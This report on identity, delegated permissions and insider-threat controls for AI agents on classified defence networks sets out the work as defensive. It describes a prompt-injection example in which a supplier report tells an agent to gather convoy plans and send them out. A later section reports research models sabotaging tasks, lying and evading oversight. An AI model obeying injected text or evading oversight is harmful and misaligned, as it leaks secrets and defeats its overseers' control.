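Basic OAuth permissions are often as broad as "read documents". The Rich Authorization Requests extension allows more detailed limits, such as one action on one document set. Another extension, token exchange, provides separate fields for the user and the program acting for her, so a log can show both. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data, uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents.

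Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST recommends a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties the token to a private key so that a thief would need both. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

The token and the key should never be in the model's input, because the model could copy them into an answer, a log or a message to another tool. The program around the model can hold them and attach them to each call.

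### The intersection of user, agent and task

An agent should be able to do something only if the user may do it, the agent may do it and the task requires it:

effective permission = U ∩ A ∩ T

U, A and T are the sets of actions that the user, the agent and the task allow. The symbol ∩ means the actions that the sets have in common. For the fuel task, the permissions might be:

| | Fuel orders | Port schedules | Convoy plans |
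|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst (U) | Read, change | Read | None |
| The fuel agent (A) | Read, change | Read | Read |
| Explaining a delay (T) | Read | Read | Read |
| **Effective permission** | **Read** | **Read** | **None** |

When an analyst asks an AI agent to explain a delay, she cannot use it to read convoy plans that she isn't allowed to see, even though the agent has access to them because some of its other users are convoy planners. This restriction prevents the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. The analyst and the agent are both allowed to change fuel orders, but the agent cannot change one during this task because explaining a delay only requires reading.

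The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example of what can happen without this rule. An organisation lets an agent write to almost any file so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. The intersection rule would block the deletion for two reasons: the employee may not delete logs, and installing an update does not require it.

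Some agents run without a user, for example to check overnight for late deliveries. With no U to narrow their access, the operator has to set A and T more tightly. The results also need labels and a list of permitted readers before anyone opens them. If several people share a task, U should include only what every one of them may do.

The rule does not solve the problem of aggregation. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. They ask for suggestions and do not propose an answer.

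### Passing the task to a second agent

Suppose the fuel agent finds that several tankers waited outside the port, and asks a port agent whether a berth was closed. The port agent may read port schedules and convoy plans but not fuel orders. Its part of the task needs only the schedules. Its effective permission is:

E₂ = E₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ T₂

E₁ is what the fuel agent could do for this task, A₂ is what the port agent may do in general, and T₂ is what the smaller task requires.

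| | Fuel orders | Port schedules | Convoy plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on by the fuel agent (E₁) | Read | Read | None |
| The port agent (A₂) | None | Read | Read |
| Checking for a closed berth (T₂) | None | Read | None |
| **Effective permission (E₂)** | **None** | **Read** | **None** |

The port agent's general right to read convoy plans does not bring them back, because they were already missing from E₁. An intersection cannot contain anything that is absent from one of its parts, so:

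E₂ ⊆ E₁ ⊆ U

The same rule would apply to every later agent in the chain, so permission could stay the same or shrink at each step but never grow. A token should also expire no later than the token of the agent that delegated the task. If the fuel agent's token has six minutes left, the port agent's token should last six minutes at most.

If the port agent needs something outside E₁, the fuel agent cannot grant it. The request must go back to the authorisation server and possibly to the analyst. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and is recorded.

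The authorisation server has to calculate the intersection when it issues the second token. Under the token exchange standard, a service decides access from the token's current permissions and the agent now using it, and earlier agents in the chain are listed only for information. A system can therefore record a delegation accurately even when it gave the second agent far too much access. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one attempt to narrow authority as it passes from program to program.

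The port agent could also leak information from its memory. If it helped a convoy planner an hour earlier and still has the convoy plans in its conversation history, it could use them in its reply to the fuel agent without opening a document. The intersection rule would not prevent this because it covers only what an agent requests. Each delegated task should therefore start with an empty history, or the system should apply the analyst's permissions to whatever the agent remembers.

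Existing standards work well for one user and one agent inside one organisation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, lists delegated authority among the complex long-term questions that highly autonomous agents raise. Long chains of delegation across several agencies would be especially hard to manage, because each agency would have to trust the others' registries and authorisation servers.

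### Documents that redirect an agent

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness to redirect the model, using text that can be in a document, an email or a tool's reply.

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to read a fuel supplier's report, and the report contains an instruction for any AI system to collect convoy plans and send them to another account. This attack involves no impersonation, so every authentication check succeeds. The agent is still running the registered code, its certificate is valid and the analyst did start the task.

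Authorisation can still stop the agent. Its effective permission does not let it access convoy plans, and its task does not include sending messages, so the enforcement point refuses both actions, however persuasive the sentence was. This works only if the enforcement point does not base permissions on the model's own description of its task.

The injected text could still cause harm through actions the task allows. It could make the agent leave a delayed tanker out of its answer or blame the wrong supplier, and no permission check would detect this. If the task included sending a summary, the agent might send fuel orders to someone who should not have them. Bell-LaPadula labels would stop this only if the recipient lacked the necessary clearance or compartments.

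The Five Eyes guidance recommends filters that look for injected instructions but describes input controls as only a partial mitigation. It also recommends separating agents into roles, such as one that reads and one that acts. As in the FIDES design, the reading agent should have no tools that change anything and should pass on only short answers in a fixed format, because a free-text summary could carry an injected instruction.

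NIST warns that even a tightly limited agent could gain more access by exploiting a software flaw or using forgotten credentials it finds. An operator should therefore run each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with only the files and connections it needs, and remove old keys and passwords from anything the agent can read.

### Asking a person to approve

A system can also pause and ask the analyst before an agent does something risky. This works well only when those decisions are rare. If she runs ten tasks a day and each takes 30 tool calls, approving every call would mean 300 decisions. NIST calls the result consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving.

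To reduce the number of requests, the analyst can approve a plan at the start, which NIST compares to a flight plan. The system then interrupts her only if the agent departs from it. The Australian Signals Directorate wants the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Its examples of such actions include sending material off the network and deleting important records.

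Agents can also use such pauses to ask for information. An agent manipulated by injected text might ask the analyst for her PIN. A classified system should never let an agent request login details, and users should know that a genuine login prompt comes from the computer, not the conversation.

### Policy in late 2026

American defence policy covers agents unevenly. The October 2025 login memorandum from the Department of Defense's chief information officer (DoD CIO) applies to individuals and roles but excludes non-person entities, so its list of approved authenticators and its limits on passwords do not apply to agents.

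An older Department of Defense instruction, DoDI 8520.03, includes "artificial intelligence bots" among the non-person entities that must authenticate before using anything not cleared for public release. A program that acts as a user in its own right must meet the same login requirements as a person. For high-risk resources, this normally means a certificate whose key is stored in hardware, or an assertion from an approved identity provider based on an equally strong login. The authenticator for a Secret resource is also classified Secret.

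These requirements are strict and awkward to apply to agents. Nobody can insert a smart card for each of several hundred agents that run for only ten minutes. An operator could instead keep the agents' keys in a hardware security module, a protected device that serves many programs. The instruction dates from 2023, and its examples of such users are mostly backup software, network scanners, scripts and unattended bots, which do the same thing each time they run.

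Perez reported for MeriTalk that a separate access policy makes the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) responsible for managing access for non-person entities. According to Mitchell, DISA has not said publicly which features it wants in its replacement identity service, so it is unclear how well that service will handle agents.

DoDI 8520.03 does not apply to systems that hold sensitive compartmented information. Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the intelligence community, said at a conference on 10 August that the government has no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies (Breaking Defense, *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'*, 2026). The article describes the emerging requirement as a digital birth certificate for people, devices and AI agents.

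Cossa's office had paid to develop a shared identity service and planned to start testing tools in operational settings in the autumn. There seem to have been no public reports by early December that the tests had begun, which is not surprising for work on intelligence networks.

An agent's registry entry records where the agent came from and who is responsible for it, much as a birth certificate does for a person. But the entry has to be updated whenever the agent changes, and an agent may get a new model one month and new tools the next. The agent also needs fresh credentials for its daily work.

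NIST is working on guidance for organisations in general. The concept paper from Booth and colleagues was open for comment from February to April 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has since released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the government's current term for AI.)

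The August blog post, which also draws on the comments, warns against shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad permissions, agents that run under a user's local account and too many approval requests. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The project is still at the planning stage. Its proposed scope leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources at first. It also leaves out retrieval-augmented generation, so the operator of a classified system would need other guidance for its search filters.

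### Broad access and least privilege

Cossa argued that AI has "completely spun" zero trust on its head. Zero trust starts by giving a user no access, or only the least they need, but agencies now give an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently". He proposed a common identity system, with detailed permissions that deliver data to exactly the functions that need it, rather than giving up on least privilege.

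Keeping an agent useful conflicts with limiting its access partly because its needs change from task to task. An agent may need 200 document collections over a year but only five for a particular task. If its token covers all 200, an injected instruction can reach 40 times as many collections as the task requires. Registering the agent for all 200 but issuing a token for only those five would limit its access during the task and still let it use the others later.

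Choosing the five collections in advance is harder. A fixed program reads the same files each time, but an agent decides what to read next based on what it has just found. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. If the system has a 90% chance of predicting each necessary collection, independently of the others, the chance of including all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In about four tasks in ten, the agent would have to stop partway and request more access.

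Software could grant those requests automatically whenever the analyst is allowed to read the collection. This would add very little delay, but an agent manipulated by injected text could keep requesting access until it had everything she is allowed to read. Asking her to approve every request would bring back consent fatigue.

A reasonable middle course is to extend an agent's read access automatically within the same project and compartment, up to a set number of collections per task. A person would have to approve access to a new compartment, any change to a record and any export. Cossa's shared identity service would help enforce these limits across agencies, but somebody would still have to choose them for each kind of task.

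The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US National Security Agency, are more cautious and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this advice would rule out almost any agent that reads Secret reports. An operator that goes ahead anyway could follow the guidance's recommendation to expand access in stages, starting with an agent that can read doctrine and supply manuals but cannot change or send anything.

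## Preventing and detecting misuse by insiders

An operator can start an AI agent with very few permissions and add more as it proves reliable. People are harder to restrict in this way, because analysts have to read secret reports to do their jobs and somebody has to maintain the servers. The insider problem concerns people whom the system has identified correctly and who hold real permissions. On an AI system with classified material, it takes several forms:

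| Who | What they can reach | Typical misuse | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | Whatever an ordinary account may search | Reading about a neighbour or a distant war, with no plan to tell anyone | Filtering by project or duty |
| Deliberate leaker | The same | Collecting material for a chat group, a journalist or a foreign government | Filtering, plus controls on printing and export |
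| Administrator | The stored files, filters, accounts and sometimes the logs | Reading files directly, or removing a filter | Splitting powers between several people |
| Cleared vendor engineer | Model files, screening software and perhaps samples of real questions | Keeping or passing on what the work exposes | Invented test data and supervised sessions |
| Someone using a stolen session | Whatever the session's owner may search | Searching under another person's name | Rechecking access and the device during the session |

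An outsider may be using a stolen session, but the log looks the same as if the real user had asked the questions. It is also hard to tell curiosity from leaking in a log, since both begin with someone reading reports unrelated to their work.

### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The job came with a Top Secret clearance and an account on JWICS, the Top Secret network. From about February 2022 he posted classified information to a group on Discord, a chat platform. At first he posted retyped paragraphs. He reportedly worried that someone would catch him transcribing at work, so he began taking documents home, and by January 2023 he was posting photographs of them. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

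The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four occasions on which people in his unit noticed something wrong:

1. In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody made a written record.
2. On 15 September, a colleague saw him copying from intelligence reports onto a sticky note. He was under orders from then on to stop taking notes and to stop research he had no need for. Nobody checked what the note said or whether he shredded it.
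3. On 25 October, he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer others with what seemed to be Top Secret information. He received another order to stop.
4. On 30 January 2023, a colleague saw him viewing intelligence again. After some discussion, the squadron gave security officials a much milder account and left out the written memoranda.

Three people who understood their duty to report these incidents deliberately did not report them. Members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". According to the Inspector General, a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months.

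The investigation also found that staff had confused access with need-to-know, and that some believed a clearance and a JWICS account entitled them to read anything they could find there. The unit had encouraged its IT specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they understood why the network mattered, which made it harder to question Teixeira's interest. On quiet nights he worked in a crew of three that looked after the air conditioning and answered the phones. Crew members could be alone for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed.

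Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on 'need to know' violations* (2023) reports that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, and removed a wing commander. The Air Force also promised to better enforce need-to-know for electronic documents.

### Abraham Lemma

After Teixeira's arrest, the State Department's intelligence bureau spent 60 days reviewing its own Top Secret network. It found signs that Abraham Lemma, a help-desk contractor, had removed classified information. ClearanceJobs' *State Department Finds a Mole While Doing a Post Teixeira Review* (2023) points out that the department's insider-threat programme had not detected him.

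Lemma's job allowed him to move information between classified and unclassified systems and to copy files to discs. He pasted text from intelligence reports into Word documents, deleted the classification markings and put Top Secret material on discs labelled unclassified. An export check that relied on the markings would have let these files through.

FedScoop reported that he copied from at least 85 reports, while ClearanceJobs puts the number at 133. The 2023 charges covered about 33 weeks, so even the higher figure averages only about four reports a week. On 3 November 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to send national defence information to the Ethiopian government, and agreed to a sentence of between 10 and almost 22 years. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) says he had worked for three agencies and had been passing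 on secrets since 2021.

### Nathan Laatsch

Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which monitors the agency's systems for misuse by insiders. In early 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information because he objected to the new American administration. That government told the United States, and an FBI agent began writing to him, posing as a foreign official.

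Laatsch copied reports by hand at his desk over three days in April. He left typed versions of nine documents on a thumb drive in a park and said he would like citizenship in return for more. In May he copied more reports, folded the pages and appeared to hide them in his socks before going home, according to court filings described in Nextgov's *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (2025). The FBI arrested him on 29 May 2025 as he handed over the second batch.

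An Alexandria man pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information. He faces up to life in prison, and sentencing is set for 27 January 2027, according to *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026). The FBI controlled both handovers of the documents, so no foreign government received them.

Copying by hand creates no print job or exported file. Video from near Laatsch's desk recorded him doing this, but ClearanceJobs notes that it is unclear whether the camera was already there or investigators had installed it to watch him. Laatsch told the FBI agent that his colleagues, whose office might have investigated him, could not easily open a case without his knowledge, because they would have to change his permissions "and I'd notice".

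### Which controls would have mattered

Routine computer monitoring does not appear to have exposed any of the three men. This is weak evidence that monitoring fails in general, because an agency that catches someone early may deal with the matter quietly. But the cases differ in ways that are useful for choosing controls:

| Control | Teixeira | Lemma | Laatsch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a person's duties before showing a report | Would have blocked nearly all his reading, since maintaining a network requires none | Would have blocked reports unrelated to his help desk work | Uncertain, because public accounts do not say which reports his job covered |
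| Approval for printing and copying to discs | Would have made it harder to take documents home, but not to retype text | Would have made the discs harder to produce, but not his handwritten notes | No effect on handwriting |
| Review of unusual reading | Would probably have worked, since colleagues noticed it without software | Might have worked, since much of the material concerned one conflict | Might have worked, though he knew his office's methods |
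| Independent handling of suspicions | Security staff would have seen the memoranda | Little effect, since nobody seems to have suspected him before the review | Would have let colleagues open a case without his noticing |

The first control is the filter that an AI system should already apply to its searches. This filter would probably have limited Teixeira and Lemma more than any alarm would have, provided that it was based on their duties as well as their clearances.

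### How a model changes what one person can gather

All three men had to find reports and then copy out what they wanted. Laatsch told his supposed contact that most reports took 40 to 60 minutes to copy and filled about two notebook pages. At that rate, his first nine documents would have taken six to nine hours.

If Teixeira had instead used an AI system that condensed ten reports into two pages, he could have copied out the main points of 90 reports in the same six to nine hours. The model would also have done the searching, which matters because he had no training as an intelligence analyst. Because the model can combine reports, his notebook could also have contained a conclusion that none of them states.

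For a leaker, a summary is less convincing than an original and may contain mistakes. Laatsch took care to preserve the wording, markings and bold type of the reports he copied.

Questions typed to a model are also better evidence of a user's intent than browsing records. A network technician who opened a web page may have been testing it, but if he asks a model where a foreign army's troops are, the question shows what he wanted to know. This helps only if the operator records the questions and someone reviews them.

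### Administrators who cannot read the files

According to the Air Force Inspector General, IT specialists need access to a system to maintain it but do not need the intelligence on it. An administrator of an AI system should therefore be able to restart the search service, check its speed and add storage without being able to search the document collection. The operator can encrypt the stored documents and give the keys to someone other than the administrator. Maintenance staff can test the software with invented reports.

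A model can only process readable text, so documents and questions are briefly unencrypted in the server's memory, where someone with full control of the server could copy them. Special processors that encrypt memory during use reduce this risk. However, a fault in the filter may still require an engineer to look at the real passage that caused it. The operator should treat such access as an exception, with a named approver, a time limit and a recording of the session.

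Time limits on administrator privileges greatly reduce the opportunity for misuse because administrators rarely need their full powers. If an engineer needs them for four hours a week, a permanent administrator account leaves them available for the other 164. With time-limited privileges, she asks for a specific power, gives a reason, and loses it automatically when the time runs out. Someone who takes over her account outside those four hours gets only an ordinary user's access.

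Two people should have to approve the most dangerous actions, such as:

- changing the code that filters documents;
- exporting part of the index or a set of model weights;
- copying files to a disc or to a lower network;
- switching off a log;
- giving someone access to a new compartment.

In a team the size of CamoGPT's, which had eight contributors in 2025, a dishonest developer would then have to persuade or deceive one of seven colleagues. Approval can become a formality among people who trust each other, and members of Teixeira's wing described that kind of trust. An approver from another office is slower but less likely to accept a change without checking it.

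### Separate custody of weights, keys and logs

Splitting up what administrators hold prevents one person from doing everything a theft requires. A workable division might be:

| Item | Who looks after it | What they should not also have |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained on classified reports | Model engineers | The keys to encrypted copies held in storage |
| Encryption keys | A security office | The encrypted files |
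| Document index | Search administrators | The power to change users' clearances or projects |
| Logs | The insider threat programme | Administrator rights on the AI system |

Theft of model weights is a particular concern because someone who copies a model trained on secret reports can question it at home for as long as they like, with no filter, log or limit on volume. A stolen index poses a similar danger if the thief also has the decryption key.

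Keeping logs away from administrators protects the evidence, since an administrator who removes a filter might otherwise delete the record of it. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), which advises American agencies, recommends keeping the details of the monitoring plan from the chief information officer's staff, who install the monitoring software, because so many of them are privileged users. It also recommends additional monitoring of privileged users.

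Laatsch's remark about noticing an investigation points to a gap in this arrangement, because his division's own staff could see the cases it investigated. Suspicions about a member of an insider threat office should go to a different office, whose case system the first office cannot access.

### Vendor engineers

Engineers from a model's vendor pose an extra difficulty because they answer to two organisations. American rules count contractors as employees for insider threat purposes, and contractors that handle classified material must also run their own insider threat programmes. The National Insider Threat Task Force lists several matters that each agency must settle with its contractors and their overseers, including how to monitor contract staff and how the two programmes share information. Until they do, either organisation may be unaware of an engineer's odd behaviour at the other.

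While Lemma was at the State Department, he worked there in the evenings and at the Justice Department by day, so each could see only part of what he did. Some agencies have agreements to share information about people they have both employed. Agencies that rely on the same vendor engineer to support their AI systems would have good reason to sign one.

The vendor's work can also be arranged so that its engineers see less classified material. If a screening classifier wrongly blocks a question, a government employee can write an invented question that causes the same fault, and the engineer can work on that instead. This takes longer, and it will sometimes fail because the fault depends on a detail of the original. In those cases the engineer can view the real text on a government computer, with a government employee present, and leave without a copy.

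### Limits on volume

A daily limit on how many reports each person may retrieve can stop someone from extracting the whole collection. The system should count the reports that the model reads rather than the questions a person asks, because ten questions may draw on 200 passages. Limits should vary by job, since an intelligence analyst writing a long study has a legitimate reason to read far more than a fuel planner does.

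When someone reaches a usage limit, the system could ask for a reason, then contact a supervisor. Locking the person out automatically would be a mistake, because legitimate use rises sharply in a crisis.

Volume limits do little to stop insiders who patiently take a few reports at a time. Any limit that let an analyst work would have allowed Lemma's four reports a week. A separate limit on reports from outside a person's own project would be more sensitive. A limit of three a week might have caught Lemma, but it would also catch many honest people with a passing question about another area. The operator would do better to treat such a limit as one signal among several.

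### What to record for each question

The record should let an investigator reconstruct what a person learned and why they said they needed it. For each question, the AI system should store:

- the person, any agent acting for her, the device and the time;
- the purpose, such as a project number that she selects when she starts a conversation;
- the question as she typed it;
- the reports and passages that the search returned, with their labels at that moment;
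- the answer;
- whether she printed, copied or exported it.

The user's purpose is easy to leave out of the record of a query because users have seldom had to state one. They can do so in a few seconds by choosing a project from a short list. Software can then compare the question with the project, and someone who repeatedly gives a false purpose will find it hard to claim carelessness. If the list is long or out of date, users will pick the first item and the field will be worthless.

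Recording the retrieved passages matters even when the answer does not quote them. If a secret appears in a newspaper, investigators can use these records to look for everyone whose answers drew on the report that contained it. The document store's log may show only the service account rather than the individual users.

A national audit standard, CNSSI 1015, lists other events that agencies should record, such as logins, use of special privileges, printing, access to the logs and attempts to disable the audit. Under the standard, privileged access outside working hours counts as a possible violation. If anyone had kept and reviewed records of printing in Teixeira's unit, his night shifts would have been an obvious period to check.

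### Who may read the records

Together, the logged questions and answers can hold material from every compartment that any user can reach. The National Insider Threat Task Force recommends classifying monitoring data at the highest level of any of its sources and limiting access to people with a need to know. Some agencies store the data on a separate network and have supervisors, peers or outside staff review what the monitoring analysts do, which the task force's guide calls "watch the watchers".

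An operator could give monitoring analysts two levels of access. Analysts would normally see only who searched, when, for which project and how many reports came back. To read a question or answer, an analyst would need a recorded reason and a second person's approval. Anyone reviewing material from a tightly held compartment would also have to be a member of that compartment. This would slow investigations slightly, but it would prevent routine monitoring from giving one person access to the whole archive.

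### User activity monitoring under CNSSD 504

The AI system's own log covers only what happens inside the application. CNSSD 504, a directive that the Committee on National Security Systems issued in February 2014, requires American agencies to also monitor what people do on the computers they use. It defines user activity monitoring as the ability to observe and record an individual's actions at any time, on any device that accesses government information.

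The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017) lists five minimum capabilities:

1. recording keystrokes;
2. capturing the full content of applications, such as email and chat;
3. capturing the screen;
4. file shadowing, which means tracking a document even after someone renames or moves it;
5. linking all of this to a specific user.

The 2024 guide gives the same first four, but its fifth is the ability to set alerts for particular actions. Agencies need both, because an alert is of little use if the person who triggered it is unknown, and nobody can monitor thousands of people by reading every keystroke.

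On an AI system, this software would capture the question and answer on the screen but not the passages that the server gave the model. Investigators therefore also need the application's log, although neither source records what someone writes on paper.

The guide also acknowledges that the software is difficult to deploy on some networks for special access programs and sensitive missions. An agency that uses another agency's network has to rely on a written agreement about what the owner will monitor and report. The same would apply if its analysts used another agency's AI platform, so the agreement should cover their questions and the reports retrieved, as well as the network.

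### Looking for unusual behaviour

Simple alerts respond to fixed events, such as copying 500 files to a disc. Behavioural analysis compares a person's activity with their own past activity or with that of colleagues in similar jobs. It could flag a network technician who starts asking about troop movements, even if the technician asks only a few questions and each one is permitted.

These methods remain optional under the directive. Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat*, a commentary written after Laatsch's arrest, argues for making them compulsory and suggests they might have detected him weeks earlier. Its writer, Michael Crosland, is an executive at DTEX Systems, which sells monitoring software. He refers to shifts in Laatsch's reading and mood, but public accounts give little detail about either. Laatsch, a specialist from the monitoring office, would also have had some idea what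 to avoid.

Unusual behaviour can also have innocent causes. A transfer, a new project or a sudden war changes what people ask, sometimes across a whole headquarters at once. Connecting the software to personnel records helps, because it can then allow for a change when someone moves to a new post.

Real cases of insider misuse are rare, so detection software is hard to train and test. PNNL's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a national laboratory's report on nuclear facilities, lists scarce data among the main difficulties, along with how subtle and adaptive the threat is. If a program caught nine offenders in a test that included only ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

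### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI system has 100,000 users, of whom 10 are malicious. A detection program flags 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It produces:

- 0.90 × 10 = 9 correct flags;
- 0.01 × 99,990 = about 1,000 false ones.

Of roughly 1,009 people flagged, nine are malicious. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is therefore:

9 ÷ 1,009 = 0.9%

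A program that sounds 90% accurate is wrong about more than 99% of the people it picks out, because honest users outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the tenth offender:

| Detection program | Malicious users flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
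| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Two independent programs, each with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, that must agree | 8 | 10 | 45% |

The last row is optimistic, because two programs that analyse the same log tend to make the same mistakes. Evidence from a different kind of source is much more valuable. In Teixeira's case, the background check had turned up negative information that his unit never received, supervisors had written memoranda that security staff never saw, and nobody was checking the printer. Agencies run central offices, often called hubs, to bring such records together, but the hubs depend on people to send the records in.

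The number of false alarms also determines what an agency can do about each one. At two hours per flag, 1,009 flags would take one analyst about a year, so an agency that checked everybody monthly would need a dozen analysts. A quick first look at each person's current project would clear most of the flags, leaving fewer for a full inquiry. Automatically suspending everyone the software flagged would, at this rate, punish about 110 honest people for each malicious one. MeriTalk quotes James Shappell, who directs the Defense Department's insider threat analysis centre, as saying that his agency wants AI to find risks earlier without losing the human part of the decision.

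### Privacy and legitimate questions

Recording every keystroke captures far more than misuse. It can include a message to a doctor, a complaint about a manager or a draft report to an inspector general. American employees with clearances must sign an agreement accepting monitoring, and the network displays a banner stating that they should expect no privacy. These measures settle whether the monitoring is legal, but not how much an agency ought to look at.

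Records made to protect secrets can also be used for other purposes. A May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief quotes an FBI budget request for software "capturing and analyzing all employee activity" and for hidden watermarks that can trace a photographed document back to an employee. The writer looked into the request after a Senate budget hearing at which senators asked the FBI director about news stories on his personal activities. Such a watermark could have helped to trace Teixeira's photographs, but it would work equally well against an employee who had told a journalist about wrongdoing that involved no secrets.

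Monitoring the users of an AI system may also discourage useful questions. Suppose the port logistics analyst notices that fuel orders do not match the published schedule and wonders whether the port is preparing for something. Her question is outside her usual work, but it may prevent a mistake. If she thinks security will question her for asking, she may keep quiet or ask a colleague in the corridor, where the conversation is neither filtered nor logged. There seems to be no public measurement of how often this happens on classified systems.

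Fear of an excessive response also discourages reporting. In the Teixeira case, colleagues who had seen the problem kept it from security officials partly because they expected the officials to overreact. People would be more willing to report if the first step were as mild as asking the user "what was this for?" Most flagged users are honest, and answering would take them only a few minutes.

Other safeguards are fairly easy to adopt. Analysts can review activity under a code number and learn the person's name only when the evidence justifies it, which also makes it harder for them to protect a friend or pursue an enemy. The National Insider Threat Task Force advises agencies to involve privacy and whistleblower protection officials when they design a programme. The agency can publish the general kinds of behaviour that lead to a review, such as repeated searches outside one's duties, and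 keep the exact thresholds secret. It should also state that contacting an inspector general through the proper channels is never a reason for suspicion.

### The model as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the AI model as a possible insider, because it has authorised access that it could misuse. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, lied and tried to get around oversight. The memorandum accepts that this does not show how they will behave in real use, but points out that most insider threat rules are written for people. It recommends adversarial testing for each use, continuous monitoring, and controls that would still limit the harm if a model evaded both.

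## Testing the controls before and after approval

Before an AI system receives real classified reports, an official must decide whether its filters, agent permissions and monitoring work well enough. In the United States this decision is the authorisation to operate (ATO), in which the official formally accepts the risk of running a particular system for a particular purpose. The usual evidence describes the system's security in general, but for an AI system the official should also ask for direct tests of what each kind of user can learn from it.

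### Who signs and on what evidence

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the authorising official as a senior government leader, often a general or a civilian of similar rank, who may be responsible for hundreds of systems. Contractors can assess a system, but only a government official can accept its risk. A military system that holds sensitive compartmented information needs an additional approval under the intelligence community's rules.

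*Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, bars the person who assesses a system from also approving it. The approving official can authorise the system, authorise it with conditions or refuse, and must explain the decision. An agency that runs copies of an AI system on its Secret and Top Secret networks needs a decision for each network.

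The official's evidence normally includes a security plan that describes the system and its safeguards, a report on the remaining risks, and a list of known faults with dates for fixing them. The safeguards come from a government catalogue of more than 1,000, of which several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems. A shared computing platform can satisfy over 80% of these for an application designed to run on it, through services such as firewalls and logging. The filter that chooses documents for each user is usually part of the application, so the platform's approval provides little evidence about the filter.

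Carroll follows an invented AI drone programme through the approval process. The assessor has one to two weeks and knows nothing about AI systems, so the engineers spend much of that time translating their work into compliance language. She also finds that a package that "looks right" gets approved more easily, however secure the system is. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to adapt the process for AI, but an assessor still needs the skills to apply it.

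### One-time and continuous authorisation

An ordinary ATO can last up to three years, though many last only one because the programme's funding is not certain for longer. It describes the system on the day of the assessment, but a vendor may replace the model several times before the approval expires.

Continuous authorisation replaces periodic renewal with constant monitoring. Under the Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a system qualifies if its operators can monitor its safeguards continuously, respond to attacks in near real time and build software through an approved process. The department's chief information security officer grants the status, which has no expiry date. A security incident or poor monitoring results can end it, but the underlying ATO may remain in force.

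The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* also requires the system to already have an authority to operate, with no faults rated High or Very High. An outside team must try to break into it within 90 days and every year after that. The developers can then release updates without a new approval each time, as long as the updates stay within agreed risk limits.

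For an AI system, this freedom is only as safe as the tests each update must pass. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the Army's Project Gatekeeper, which opened on 23 October 2026, lets vendors submit code for automated security testing and get results in near real time. Such tests can find a flaw in a program, but they would not show that a port analyst can retrieve a convoy plan because someone connected the search program to the wrong service account.

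In September 2025 the department also announced a successor to its whole risk management process, promising a "constant ATO posture". Eleven months later, Carroll still said that continuous monitoring was rarely achieved and that officials returned to most systems only when an approval expired.

### Zero trust and shared approvals in late 2026

The Department of Defense's minimum standard for zero trust, called the target level, requires 91 outcomes by 30 September 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The Department of War's *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025) applies that date to unclassified and Secret information technology and gives fiscal year 2032 for a more advanced level.

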